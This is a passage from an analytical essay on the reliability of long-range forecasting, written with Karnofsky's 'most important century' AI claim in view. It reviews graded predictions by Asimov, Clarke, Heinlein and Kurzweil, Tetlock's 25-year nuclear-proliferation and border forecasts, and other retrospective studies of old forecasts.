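Arb's difficulty ratings address this problem only in part. Heinlein did much worse on the predictions rated 4 or 5, with 1 correct and 16 incorrect. But Asimov's hit rate on such predictions was 48 percent and Clarke's was 58 percent, both higher than their overall rates, which is odd if these predictions were harder. Knowing the outcomes may have influenced the graders, who had to guess decades later how surprising each prediction once was. Arb also labeled the top rating "prescient", which hardly fits a failed prediction.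 The strictest category, difficult predictions about technology with a definite date, contains only 25 predictions from the three writers combined. Of these, 11 were correct, 7 were incorrect and 7 were ambiguous or near misses.

Dividing the predictions by subject is more informative. Excluding the ambiguous ones, the three writers together got 51 percent of their predictions about technological capabilities right, but only 35 percent of those about how technology would affect the economy and culture. Each writer did better on capabilities, with Asimov at 73 percent versus 32, Clarke at 51 versus 40 and Heinlein at 41 versus 19. The argument for a pivotal century depends on both kinds of prediction, about what AI will be able to do and about how that will affect the economy and the distribution of power.

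### Arguments over the grades

When Karnofsky posted his findings on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, readers contested individual grades. Arb had offered to pay for corrections, and the person who collected its data replied to readers in the comments.

Readers prompted some simple corrections. Arb had given Heinlein credit for predicting that a continent-wide radar network under an electronic "brain" would control all aircraft. A reader called simon pointed out that autopilots are not centralised control. The data collector agreed and proposed to change the grade to ambiguous, though simon would have called it a complete miss. Another reader asked why Asimov had expected permanent space cities by 2000. The passage gave no date more precise than the year 3000, so Arb moved the prediction to its unresolved list.

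Other disagreements lasted, such as one over Heinlein's 1949 claim that interplanetary travel was waiting at the reader's front door, cash on delivery. The data collector took this as a forecast of routine trips for consumers, which would make it wrong. Simon took it to mean that the technology would exist for anyone willing to pay the enormous cost, which is at least arguable. Both had read the passage, and they could not have settled what Heinlein meant by learning more about space travel. The data collector accepted that most of the entries were very unlike the questions forecasters write now, whose conditions are clear enough for anyone to check the answer.

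One commenter suggested that picking the Big Three may have favoured good predictors after all, since science fiction authors become classics partly because their imagined futures age well. Asimov was also a prolific science writer, and television programmes often invited him to talk about the future. This weakens the study as evidence about ordinary writers, but it matters less if today's AI forecasters are also unusually well informed, because Asimov would then be a reasonable comparison.

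### Luu's stricter review

Later in 2022 Dan Luu, a programmer and blogger, reviewed a different group and reached a much harsher conclusion. He started from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists to avoid choosing people by their results. He graded their predictions literally. If a prediction had several parts, all of them had to come true. He counted near misses as misses and did not count a statement that something "may" happen as a prediction.

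On this basis, Kurzweil got 4 predictions right out of 59, or about 7 percent. Counting three doubtful items as correct makes it 7 out of 62. Michio Kaku, a physicist who writes popular science books, got about 3 percent right in roughly the first half of *Visions* (1997). Patrick Dixon, a British business author, got 8 out of 79, or 10 percent, in the opening part of *Futurewise* (1998). Luu discussed five others from the list at length but could not give them comparable percentages, because they had written too vaguely, looked too far ahead or left too few predictions he could check. He thought most of the predictions he could check were wrong.

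Luu's literal reading usually lowered the scores. Kurzweil predicted that by 2009 people would use personal computers the size of rings, pins, credit cards and books, and Luu gave no credit because only the book-sized ones existed. Occasionally the literal reading raised a score. Dixon expected digital cameras to rival film in image quality by 2020, and Luu marked this correct even though Dixon had plainly underestimated the cameras, which reached that quality many years earlier.

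Luu thought these futurists failed mostly because they knew their subjects superficially and applied one or two big ideas, such as exponential growth, to everything. Dixon was roughly right that telephone lines would become cheaper, and concluded that homes would have many of them, even though he also expected mobile phones and digital technologies to catch on faster than they did. In *Future Shock* (1970), Alvin Toffler cited the rapidly rising speed of human travel as one of the trends that would overwhelm people, but travel speeds then stopped rising.

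Luu contrasted these futurists with people who knew their fields in detail. In 2004, the software engineer Steve Yegge made nine gradable predictions about computing. Luu gave him 4.5 out of 9 on a literal reading, and 7 or 8 if getting the direction right was enough. Internal Microsoft memos from the 1990s, by Bill Gates and Nathan Myhrvold among others, were too vague about dates to score, but Luu thought them even more impressive because they were more ambitious. The memos explained, for example, how the web browser could become a platform more important than any operating system.

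This comparison is weaker than the rest of the review. Luu found no one on his list with a good record, so he chose Yegge and the Microsoft executives from memory because he already believed they had done well. He admits that this could introduce considerable bias, and Cowen warned against this kind of selection. Luu defends his choice of Yegge by pointing out that Yegge kept being right after Luu first noticed him. But Yegge was mostly looking five to ten years ahead within his own industry. His success suggests that detailed knowledge helps over that period, but we can't infer from it whether such knowledge still helps over fifty years.

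Luu also graded alone, whereas Arb used several graders and paid outsiders to find mistakes. He left a few of Kurzweil's predictions unchecked, reasoning that the hit rate was already too low for them to matter. This probably made little difference to the total, but a grader who expects failure should be especially careful about stopping early. Luu did publish his grades, and often his reasons, so readers can regrade the predictions themselves.

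### Did Karnofsky round up?

Luu accused Karnofsky of resolving each doubtful point favourably, as futurists do when they report their own successes. He objected to leaving near misses out of the calculation. He also thought that some of the entries Arb counted as correct predictions were not predictions. One was a series of questions about whether computers might make professional sport less interesting. Another said that computers "may well" come to foster human creativity to the full, which cannot be proved wrong because it only says what may happen. A third expected the consequences of pollution to become more apparent, but that trend was already under way and so was likely to continue for a while.

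The criticism of Karnofsky's rounding is fair. He describes Asimov as getting about half his predictions right and puts Heinlein closer to 35 percent, but his own table gives 44 and 32 percent. The differences are small, but they make the futurists look more accurate, as does leaving out the near misses. Arb itself had warned that the predictions were usually very vague and that hardly any named both a year and a measurable threshold.

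Stricter grading could not plausibly remove the whole gap between the two reviews. To bring Clarke from 40 percent down to Dixon's 10 percent, a grader would have to reject about 97 of his 129 correct predictions. Luu thought a stricter count would lower the three writers' scores substantially but still leave them well above the futurists he had reviewed. Part of the gap must therefore come from the predictions themselves. Karnofsky noticed that many of Clarke's correct predictions amounted to saying that progress would not be very exciting, while Kurzweil almost always expected exciting progress.

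The two men were also measuring different things. Under Luu's rules, a prediction that an invention will arrive by 2010 gets the same score whether it arrives in 2011 or never. This is appropriate when people have to act on the date, but a late arrival matters much less for the claim about this century. A forecaster who expects transformative AI in 2050 can be off by several decades and still be right about the century. Vagueness is a more serious problem. Karnofsky's claim refers to the "main force in world events" and to a century that is the most important "in one sense or another". Success with loosely worded predictions is evidence only for a loosely worded version of this claim.

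Even if the old record is poor, today's forecasters might do better. Karnofsky says that the Big Three gave almost no reasoning and no probabilities, whereas the forecasts of transformative AI he uses draw on surveys of hundreds of researchers and on reports that took thousands of hours. Many of the people involved had also trained in calibration. John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, doubted this in the comments on Karnofsky's post. He guessed that serious forecasts from consulting firms and think tanks do somewhat worse than the Big Three, because their writers want to look respectable as well as be accurate. Arb's data collector replied that the novelists had wanted to be entertaining, which distracts from accuracy at least as much. Neither gave figures, so their exchange doesn't settle the question.

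Luu answered that stating probabilities helps only when they come from an understanding of the subject. That seems right, and it means readers cannot judge a forecast by its procedure alone. They have to examine the evidence behind the numbers, which is harder than checking whether the author has trained in calibration.

### Five scores for Kurzweil

The disagreement is clearest for Kurzweil, because so many people have graded him. Peter Diamandis, who founded Singularity University with him, reported that 115 of Kurzweil's 147 predictions were correct and another 12 were essentially correct, off by only a year or two, for a total of 86 percent. Luu's 7 percent comes from the Wikipedia list of predictions that Diamandis had cited to support the 86 percent figure.

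Two projects by the researcher Stuart Armstrong fall between these extremes. He asked volunteers, largely from LessWrong, to rate predictions that Kurzweil made in 1999 as true, weakly true, undecidable, weakly false or false. In 2013 they rated 172 predictions about 2009, and in 2020 they rated 105 predictions about 2019.

| Predictions | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 147 since the 1990s | Kurzweil's claim, reported by Diamandis | 86% correct or nearly so |
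| 172 about 2009 | Armstrong's volunteers, all ratings added together | Favourable and unfavourable about equal |
| 105 about 2019 | Armstrong's volunteers, all ratings added together | 12% true, 52% false |
| The same 105 | Luu's average rating for each prediction | 3% true, 30% false |
| 59 from Wikipedia | Luu's literal grading | 7% correct |

Luu objected to adding all the ratings together because volunteers could skip predictions, so predictions with more ratings had more influence on the total. The 12 percent figure therefore describes the ratings and may differ from the share of predictions that were true. When Luu instead averaged the ratings for each prediction, only 3 of the 105 rounded to "true". Another weakness of the 2009 ratings is that only Armstrong rated all 172 predictions, one other volunteer rated 68 percent of them, and nobody else rated even half.

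He also attributed the 12 percent figure to Karnofsky, but it does not appear in Karnofsky's post. Karnofsky reported that 52 percent of the predictions for 2019 were false and that unfavourable judgements outnumbered favourable ones by almost three to one. He called this much worse than the result for 2009, and he rated Kurzweil's overall record between "mediocre" and "fine". He did not hide the bad result, but his verdict seems generous, at least for the 2019 predictions.

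Averaging can also mislead, because if half the volunteers call a prediction true and half call it false, the average is "undecidable", which may be nobody's opinion. Averaging therefore reduces both extremes, and Luu's method cut the share of plainly false predictions from 52 to 30 percent as well as the share of true ones. Of the 105 predictions, 14 are true by the most common rating and 6 by the median rating. Removing the nine volunteers who skipped the most predictions doesn't change these results. Volunteers most often rated the prediction that cochlear implants would be effective and widely used as "true", but many rated it false or weakly false, probably because they had different ideas of what "widely used" means.

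Depending on how the ratings are summarised, between 3 and 13 percent of the predictions about 2019 were plainly true. Favourable and unfavourable ratings were about equal for predictions ten years ahead, but only about one in four ratings was favourable for predictions twenty years ahead. Two sets of ratings of one forecaster's predictions cannot establish how quickly accuracy declines, but they give some support to the suspicion that a respectable record at ten years may not hold over longer periods.

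### Kahn and Wiener

Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener were professional futurists whose book *The Year 2000* (1967) listed one hundred technical innovations they thought "very likely" in the last third of the twentieth century. Albright (2002) assessed the whole list in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, which avoids having to choose which predictions to count. Albright reported that a panel of technologists and futurists judged fewer than half of the forecasts good and timely. Karnofsky gives the figure as about 45 percent.

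In the panel's results, about 80 percent of the forecasts in computers and communication were correct, compared with less than about 50 percent in every other field. Albright attributed the difference to trends already visible in 1967. Computing and communication technologies were becoming steadily cheaper and more capable, so a forecaster could ask what people would do with much better versions of them. He advised forecasters to look for similar trends today.

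This is sensible advice, but Kurzweil and Toffler thought they were following it. Luu criticizes Kurzweil for extending the general shape of a curve without learning enough about the engineering that produced it. By about 2000, computer engineering undergraduates were already learning that some of the old sources of faster chips were running out. Albright had more than thirty years of hindsight to help him identify the lasting trends, but a forecaster has to judge which rising curves will continue, and she needs to know why they are rising to do that.

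Luke Muehlhauser, who studied the record of futurism for Open Philanthropy, concluded that Kahn and Wiener were grossly overconfident. He took "very likely" to mean a probability of 90 to 95 percent. On that reading, only 5 to 10 of the hundred innovations should have failed to appear, but about 55 did. In response, Karnofsky distinguished overconfidence from ignorance. He sees people repeatedly getting 40 to 50 percent of their interesting predictions right, and looking foolish because they expressed them with far too much certainty.

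The distinction is sound. If Kahn and Wiener had given each item a 45 percent probability, the same list would have been perfectly calibrated. Their failures show that readers should not have believed them when they called the items "very likely", but don't show how much the two men knew.

But a hit rate of 45 percent does not show that Kahn and Wiener knew much, either. That depends on what share of predictions would have come true if someone with no special knowledge had written the list while trying to sound equally interesting. If that share would have been 10 percent, Kahn and Wiener knew a good deal, but if it would have been 40 percent, their expertise added very little. Karnofsky raises this problem himself when he asks whether getting half one's predictions right is any better than flipping a coin. He answers it by judging how obvious the predictions seem. That is reasonable when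 nothing better is available, but two honest people can disagree about the same predictions, as he and Luu do.

### From a hit rate to one large claim

Karnofsky argues that forecasts of transformative AI might be like Asimov's, with a hit rate of about 50 percent on hard questions, or like Heinlein's and mostly worthless, and that even this is enough to take the claim about this century seriously. If a reader accepts Arb's hit rates for their difficult predictions, 48 percent for Asimov and 6 percent for Heinlein, and considers the two cases equally likely, the average is 27 percent.

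This calculation treats the claim as a typical difficult prediction. A commenter on Karnofsky's post objected that an explosion of scientific progress and the uploading of human minds are far more dramatic than any example in Arb's study. The objection matters because a hit rate depends on what is being predicted as well as on the predictor's skill.

A likelihood ratio separates a forecaster's skill from the prior probability of what he predicts. Suppose a forecaster predicts events of a kind that happen 20 percent of the time, and half of his predictions come true. His prediction raises an event's odds from 1 to 4 to even, so it has a likelihood ratio of 4. If he predicts something with a prior of 1 percent, the same ratio raises its probability to only about 4 percent. With a prior of 10 percent, the probability rises to about 31 percent. His skill is the same in all three cases, but we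 can't work out these probabilities from his 50 percent hit rate without knowing the prior.

Even this assumes that he is as good at telling true claims from false ones when the claims are enormous as when they are ordinary. We can't learn from the counts by Arb, Luu, Armstrong and Albright whether futurists are, because the predictions counted were mostly about particular technologies and their uses, and hardly any were as large as the claim about this century.

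A low hit rate can also hide some skill. If a forecaster predicts events of a kind that happen 2 percent of the time and is right about 10 percent of them, his predictions have a likelihood ratio of about 5.4, higher than that of the forecaster in the example above who is right half the time. People sometimes defend Kurzweil this way, arguing that his predictions were bold and many should be expected to fail. Luu replies that the successes have to be bold too. If someone makes 40 dull predictions and 22 wild ones, and gets 7 of the dull ones and none of the wild ones right, the wild failures don't make the dull successes more impressive. Luu thought Kurzweil's successes were mostly dull. For example, Kurzweil correctly predicted that the world economy would avoid a general collapse before 2019.

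These studies are weaker evidence than the number of predictions suggests. The 458 graded predictions in Arb's table come from only three writers, so in important respects the sample size is three. Clarke made 325 of the predictions, many of them about rockets and space travel. If he misjudged how much governments would spend on space, dozens of his predictions would have failed for the same reason.

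Forecasters can also easily get an excellent record by predicting that nothing dramatic will happen. Luu mentions the economist Bryan Caplan, who reports having won all 23 of his public bets, mostly by waiting for other people to make unrealistic claims and then betting against them. Caplan's decision to bet against a claim is good evidence against it. But as Luu points out, somebody who follows this strategy will not predict a great change until it is already very likely. In the early eighteenth century, such a person could have won nearly every bet and still missed the industrial revolution.

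An anonymous commenter on Karnofsky's post suggested making the comparison fairer by checking what sceptics at the time said about each old prediction, whether they were right, and whether they were right for the reasons they gave. If the sceptics had usually understood the technology better than the futurists, that would favour people who now make specific objections about AI. If they had simply distrusted bold predictions and usually been right, that would favour a general doubt about long-range prediction.

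## What do systematic studies of long-range forecasting show?

People disagree about how often Asimov, Clarke and Kurzweil were right, largely because the three men did not write their predictions to be graded. Researchers have tried to get better evidence by applying fixed rules to large collections of old forecasts. A few have instead asked people for probabilities on precise questions and waited decades to check them, which works better.

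### Why old forecasts teach so little

In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) looked for evidence about forecasts made at least ten years ahead. Most of the arguments he found for or against the feasibility of such forecasting were anecdotal, citing a few old predictions that now look prescient or a few that failed badly. He also found a handful of studies that graded large collections of forecasts, but concluded that it was difficult to learn much of value from these studies.

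Some long-range forecasts are hard to check because they are vague. In 1964 forecasters predicted that a central data storage facility "with wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. The decade in which this came true depends on whether "wide access" means thousands, millions or billions of users. Precise forecasts can also be hard to check. A 1980 forecast was that 400 cities would have more than a million people in 2000, but researchers later found no figures for that exact year, and nobody had said what counted as a city.

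Forecasters also rarely said how confident they were, so nobody can check their calibration. Words such as "likely" are too vague to solve this. In a note to the review, Open Philanthropy repeats a story that the American Joint Chiefs of Staff told President Kennedy in 1961 that the Bay of Pigs invasion had a "fair chance" of success. The man who wrote those words later said he had meant odds of 3 to 1 against.

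The most serious problem may be the lack of a baseline, as with Kahn and Wiener's list. A baseline is the score that a simple method would have got on the same questions. Muehlhauser suggests polling educated people at the time of the forecast, or extending the existing trend in a straight line. Hardly any of the old exercises allow a comparison with either baseline.

He adds that most forecasters had little incentive to be accurate. As far as he could tell, nobody connected with the most prominent forecasting exercises ever went back to check the forecasts. It is also unclear how much we can learn about present forecasters from past ones. Many of Open Philanthropy's staff had trained in calibration and knew the forecasting research, but they wrote their questions quickly and often had no base rate to start from, so they might do better or worse than earlier forecasters.

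If these objections are right, nobody can score most old forecasts fairly, so those forecasts support neither Karnofsky's view that futurists did fine nor the sceptic's view that they did badly.

### Grading forecasts by the hundred

In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) tested whether nine attributes of a forecast, including its method, affected its accuracy. They used 300 technology forecasts that they had analysed for the US Defense Department. Only the method and the time horizon made a statistically significant difference. Forecasts based on quantitative information were more accurate than others, and forecasts more than ten years ahead were less accurate than shorter-range ones.

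Fye's team also found that predicted events were as likely to happen earlier than forecast as later, which is surprising because futurists have a reputation for predicting events too soon. Forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than those about other technologies. Albright had noticed a similar advantage for computing forecasts in Kahn and Wiener's list and attributed it to steady trends, but nothing in the newer data explained it.

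Muehlhauser then commissioned a follow-up from the same firm that considered only long-range forecasts but also covered subjects such as population, energy and the economy. He chose documents whose authors had worked seriously to say what was likely, usually for a demanding audience such as a national government. They included *The Year 2000*, *The Limits to Growth* and the first report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. For *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, Mullins (2018) extracted 769 forecasts from 16 documents, determined the outcomes of 435, and analysed 423 after removing outliers.

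Mullins counted a forecast as a success if the predicted date was off by no more than 30 percent of the forecast's time horizon. For example, an event predicted in 1990 for 2000 had to happen between 1997 and 2003. By this standard, every forecasting method beat uninformed guessing. Forecasts that extended trends did better than those that relied on expert opinion, and economic forecasts did worst. Forecasts more than 20 years ahead were no less accurate than forecasts ten years ahead.

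The 30 percent rule partly explains that last result, which makes it less encouraging for long-range forecasting. A ten-year forecast could miss by three years and still pass, while a thirty-year forecast could miss by nine. Longer-range forecasts could therefore have missed by many more years without having a lower success rate.

Muehlhauser also distrusts the comparison with guessing, both here and in the earlier study by Fye and colleagues. Mullins's baseline was a random guess about when an event would first happen, but many of the forecasts were not about that. One was that fusion power would not be a significant source of energy in 2000. Many such forecasts received a timing error of zero, as if they had correctly predicted the exact date of an event.

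Under the same treatment, some reasonable forecasts were also graded incorrect. In 1978 someone predicted that 55.2 percent of Canadian women aged 15 to 64 would be employed in 1990. The true figure was 58.5 percent, about three points higher, but the forecast was incorrect under Mullins's rules because employment had already reached 55 percent in 1985. That was five years early, just outside the window allowed for a twelve-year forecast. Muehlhauser advises against drawing major conclusions from the results, though he thinks other researchers could regrade the collection by better methods.

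### What "Expert Political Judgment" measured

The study sceptics cite most often is *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), by the psychologist Philip Tetlock. From the 1980s onwards, he asked specialists to estimate the probability of political and economic outcomes, such as a ruling party keeping its majority or a country's growth speeding up. Many people remember him as concluding that experts did no better than chimpanzees throwing darts, and that forecasts were worthless beyond about five years.

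The book contained almost no data on the second point. Tetlock had asked some 10-year and 25-year questions, but by 2005 only a few of the 10-year questions and none of the 25-year ones had come due. The forecasts he called "long-term" were mostly for three to five years ahead. He encouraged the popular reading in *Superforecasting* (2015), where he and Dan Gardner wrote that the accuracy of his experts had "declined toward chance five years out".

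Muehlhauser found that forecasting accuracy declined less over time than he had expected. Tetlock used a discrimination score, which measures how much of the variation in outcomes the forecasts captured. Converted into percentages, the experts' scores were about 16 percent in the short term and 13 percent in the long term, compared with about 14 and 13 percent for people forecasting outside their own field. Over the longer period, calibration worsened slightly for the experts and improved slightly for the others. These results are poor at either range, but extrapolating from them does not give a score of zero at five years.

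Most questions in Tetlock's later Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament, ran for one to six months, so it cannot settle how well people forecast over the long range. Its best participants, whom Tetlock called superforecasters, were about as accurate a year before a question closed as they were four months before. Ordinary participants did roughly no better than chance a year ahead. This slightly supports the idea that skilled forecasters lose accuracy slowly, but a year is much shorter than a century.

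### Nuclear weapons and borders, 1988 to 2022

*Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, by Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, scores forecasts made in 1997 on Tetlock's 25-year questions, the last of which came due in 2022, and a smaller set from 1988. It contrasts two schools of thought. "Radical sceptics" hold that small accidents change the course of history so easily that nobody can show real skill at long range, and that apparent skill is luck. "Moderate meliorists" expect accuracy to fall with time, but at different rates for different subjects, leaving some things predictable decades ahead.

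To give forecasters a fair chance, the researchers chose conditions that change slowly and rarely, but not so rarely that anyone could predict them. They asked how likely each of about 20 countries was to officially declare that it had nuclear weapons, backed by a test explosion, within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 they also asked 40 questions about whether a country's borders would change through secession, war or negotiation.

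Thirteen people made forecasts in 1988 and 34 did in 1997. Four of the first group and eleven of the second counted as experts on nuclear proliferation, mainly because they said they had worked or written on it. Nine of the second group counted as experts on borders. The others were well-educated generalists or specialists in other subjects. The forecasters spent about a minute on each country.

Tetlock and colleagues graded the answers with the Brier score, the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. For example, North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006, so someone who in 1997 had given this a 70 percent chance within 25 years would score (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09, and someone who had given it 50 percent would score 0.25. Forecasters can expect their best score by stating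 the probability they really believe.

A person who always answers 50 percent scores 0.25 whatever happens, but that score is easy to beat when events are rare. If 12 percent of the events happen, a person who always answers zero scores 0.12, and one who always answers 12 percent scores about 0.10. The researchers used both harder baselines. The second has an unfair advantage, since nobody in 1988 or 1997 could have known the exact rate for the next 25 years.

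| Subject | Years ahead | Always zero | Always the base rate | Non-experts | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 5 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons | 10 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear weapons | 25 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders | 5 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders | 10 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders | 25 | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

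Over all three periods, the proliferation experts scored 0.034 and the non-experts 0.057. The experts gave higher probabilities to the countries that did go nuclear (an average of 72 percent at 25 years, against 52 percent from non-experts) and lower probabilities to those that didn't. When experts gave a country more than a 50 percent chance, they were wrong 23 percent of the time, compared with 45 percent for non-experts.

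Experts and non-experts did about equally well at forecasting border changes, scoring 0.097 and 0.092, a difference that was not statistically significant. Both groups missed many changes. In more than half of the cases where a border did change, the forecaster had given the change less than an even chance.

Error also grew faster on borders, by about 0.005 a year compared with 0.002 for nuclear weapons, or 2.5 times as fast. Both figures are rounded, so the true ratio could be anywhere from about 1.8 to 3.7. Some of the growth also reflects harder questions rather than declining skill, because more borders change in 25 years than in 5. Comparing the forecasters with the base rate partly corrects for this. On borders, their error was about a third lower than the base rate's at 5 years, but only about an eighth lower at 25. On nuclear weapons, the experts' error was still half the base rate's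 at 25 years.

So the strongest form of scepticism, that nobody can predict anything useful about politics 25 years ahead, looks wrong. But the border results also show that little of a forecaster's advantage may remain after 25 years, even on questions that researchers picked to be manageable.

### Three countries and many zeros

The proliferation result rests on very few events. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea joined the declared nuclear powers, and because the researchers asked about Pakistan and North Korea in both years, these three countries supplied all five positive outcomes among the 42 questions. The researchers put the probability that chance alone would produce the experts' advantage at less than one in a thousand, but their calculation treats 126 combinations of question and period as separate observations. Someone who correctly judged in 1997 that Pakistan was close to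 a test got credit for that one judgment three times, at 5, 10 and 25 years.

Sixty-five percent of the answers were zero. Forecasters could choose only multiples of 10 percent, and were instructed to round down if they thought the chance was nearer to zero than to 10 percent. The rounding hardly affects Brier scores, but it hides the difference between a 1 percent and a 4 percent risk, which matters a great deal for catastrophes. The zeros also suggest that many questions were easy. A sceptic can say that any newspaper reader would have ruled out Sweden and Brazil. Tetlock and colleagues reply that the experts still beat the non-experts on the hard cases alone, whether these were the three countries that acquired nuclear weapons or a longer list with Iran, Iraq, Syria and Libya.

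They also examined how the scores would have changed if history had gone differently. Iran was the only close call they judged moderately plausible, and experts had given it a 52 percent chance over 25 years. If Iran had tested a weapon, the experts' advantage would have been slightly larger. But if a nuclear weapon had been used in war between 1997 and 2007, the experts would have done worse than the non-experts on that question, with a Brier score of 0.85 against 0.73, because they had considered nuclear war less likely. Forecasters with a good record in quiet decades may therefore be people who would have missed the most important event.

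The forecasters were also weak at reasoning about time. If a risk stays constant and the periods are independent, the chance of at least one occurrence over T periods is 1 − (1 − f)ᵀ, where f is the chance in one period. A 10 percent chance in five years therefore implies 19 percent in ten years and 41 percent in twenty-five. Most people who began with 10 percent or more did not raise their estimates enough for longer periods, though the proliferation experts came closest. An annual risk of 1 percent compounds to about 63 percent over a century, so this mistake would be far larger in a forecast about the whole twenty-first century.

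Tetlock and colleagues fitted curves to their scores and extended them to 100 years. At that range, the proliferation experts still comfortably beat a person who always answers 50 percent, while the border forecasters fall to that person's level just after 50 years. I would put little weight on this, because the curves are fitted to just three time horizons and always answering 50 percent is an easy strategy to beat.

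The researchers acknowledge most of these problems. They call the study exploratory and concede to the sceptics that it posed "easy questions in a placid period of history". They propose that the two schools agree in advance on new questions, with each nominating some it expects to count against the other, and state how far each possible result would change their minds. Without such commitments, either school can explain away almost any data, the sceptics by calling successes flukes and the meliorists by blaming failures on poor working conditions.

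### Why the experts did better on the bomb

Three political scientists published commentaries on the study, and *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, by Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, replies to all three. It reports that Treisman (2024), in *What is predictable?*, explains the difference between the two subjects by "causal regularity". On this account, even an amateur can predict an event whose causes are very regular, nobody can predict one whose causes are very irregular, and expertise helps in between. A country needs certain materials, skills and motives to build a bomb, and specialists know what they are. Borders change for many different reasons, and few people understand the politics of Sri Lanka, Canada and Sudan equally well.

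Solingen (2024), in *Nuclear cascades or more of the same?*, suggested that the generalists had relied too much on one big theory, that states eventually build their own bombs if they face nuclear-armed rivals and cannot fully trust their allies. Luu made a similar complaint about futurists who apply one idea to everything. The forecasts partly fit Solingen's explanation. Generalists gave higher probabilities than experts to Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and Saudi Arabia, none of which built a bomb. But they also gave higher probabilities to a dozen countries that the theory did not single out, and lower ones to Iran, so they may simply have known less.

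Poast, in *Prediction in international relations is hard, sometimes*, thinks yes-or-no questions are the wrong test, because a good theory predicts what will happen under certain conditions. He cites John Mearsheimer's 1990 prediction that Europe would return to the wars of its past. The major powers of western and central Europe have not fought one another since, but Mearsheimer had assumed that NATO would dissolve, and it expanded instead. Poast therefore considers the forecast quite accurate.

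That seems too generous. NATO survived, so we can't check Mearsheimer's forecast of what would happen without it, and someone who thought NATO irrelevant to peace in western Europe could cite the same evidence. Conditional forecasts may well be more useful to a government that can influence the conditions, but they are also harder to refute, and a forecast with enough conditions attached can't be refuted at all.

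### Populations and temperatures

Forecasts of measured quantities avoid some of these arguments, since anyone can compare the prediction with the outcome, but they still need a baseline. One precise forecast in Muehlhauser's review, made in 1980, was that world population would grow from 4.1 billion in 1975 to 6.35 billion in 2000. The actual figure was about 6.1 billion, so the forecast was only 4 percent too high. But population had been growing by about 75 million a year in the early 1970s, and extending that trend to 2000 gives roughly 6 billion, which is at least as close.

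How accurate a forecast looks also depends on whether we measure the error in the level or in the change. The same forecast was off by 4 percent for total population but overstated the increase by about an eighth. Similarly, a 1972 forecast put the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air at 380 parts per million in 2000, and it turned out to be about 370. The error in the level is under 3 percent, but the forecast overstated the rise since 1972 by almost a quarter. Forecasts of the level of a slowly changing quantity look accurate because most of the final value was already there at the start.

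Poast calls population growth over several decades notoriously difficult to forecast, even though demographers have plentiful data and governments badly want accurate answers. World population 25 years ahead is probably the easiest case, because most of the people who will be alive then have already been born, as have most of the women who will have children in the meantime, and migration between countries cancels out. Forecasters looking 75 years ahead have to predict how many children will be born to people who do not yet exist.

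Climate models let us separate the part of a forecast that depends on physics from the part that depends on human choices. In 2020 the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather and three colleagues compared 17 projections of global temperature, published between 1970 and 2007, with the temperatures later observed. Ten matched within the margin of error. When the researchers replaced the modellers' assumptions about greenhouse gas levels and other influences on the climate with the actual values, 14 matched. Modellers had mostly understood how the climate responds to carbon dioxide, but some had misjudged how much of it people would emit.

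This is a better use of conditions than Mearsheimer's, because researchers could later insert the real emissions and check whether the rest of the forecast held. It also shows that a long-range forecast can be partly reliable. The physics in the projections was good even though the economics was doubtful, so it would have been a mistake to distrust both equally.

### What makes some things predictable far ahead

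In a LessWrong forum comment on *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, a former prediction-market trader objected that the title's question has no general answer. He was more than 99.99 percent sure that the Sun would exist in ten years, but had no idea how a coin tossed in ten years would land. Both predictions cover ten years, so the length of time cannot explain why the coin is harder to predict.

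The evidence in this section suggests that forecasters do better when the quantity changes slowly, when a few stable causes drive it, and when those causes would be hard for a few people to alter. World population over 25 years and the warming effect of carbon dioxide meet most of these conditions, and nuclear proliferation meets some. Tetlock and colleagues suspect that the answers to four questions would reproduce most of the experts' proliferation forecasts: whether a country has an active weapons programme, whether it believes its existence is threatened, whether alliances could reassure it, and whether outside pressure or help could persuade it to stop.

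A longer horizon can even make prediction easier. In Treisman's own research, for example, the effect of economic development on democracy is easier to forecast over a long period than a short one. The start of a particular democracy may depend on a protest or the death of a ruler, but over decades such chance events matter less than the steady effect of rising incomes.

Past stability is a less reliable guide when the claim is that something will break with the past. Tetlock and colleagues expect accuracy to fall faster when the underlying rate of events changes, as it would in a sudden wave of secessions. They worry that such a change might hurt the best forecasters' accuracy most, because they have adapted so well to ordinary conditions. But always expecting continuity is not a safe substitute for judgement either. On nuclear weapons, always answering "no change" matched the experts at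 5 years but had more than twice their error at 25.

The 1997 forecasters also estimated the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within 100 years. Nobody had done so since 1945, so they had no later case to learn from. The proliferation experts were more accurate than the others at 10 and 25 years, but their average estimate for 100 years was 40 percent, close to the non-experts' 42 percent.

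## Which past predictions is the claim about this century comparable to?

The answer to Cowen's question about past thinkers depends on which of their predictions we compare with Karnofsky's. Preachers who announced the end of the world have all been wrong so far. Research fields that set out to build something ambitious have often succeeded, though usually after many decades. Robin Hanson found a set of past events that makes an enormous change within about a century look likely. Sceptics and believers can therefore draw opposite conclusions from the historical record.

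### Why the record often beats a detailed plan

In 1993 the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo described a forecasting mistake that Kahneman had helped to make in the 1970s, when he joined a team in Israel that was writing a school curriculum on judgement and decision-making. After about a year, each member wrote down how long the remaining work would take, and the estimates ranged from 18 to 30 months. Kahneman then asked the team's curriculum expert how long similar teams had needed from the same stage. The expert recalled that about 40 percent had never finished and that the others had taken seven to ten years. Kahneman's team, which the expert thought slightly weaker than average, finished eight years later.

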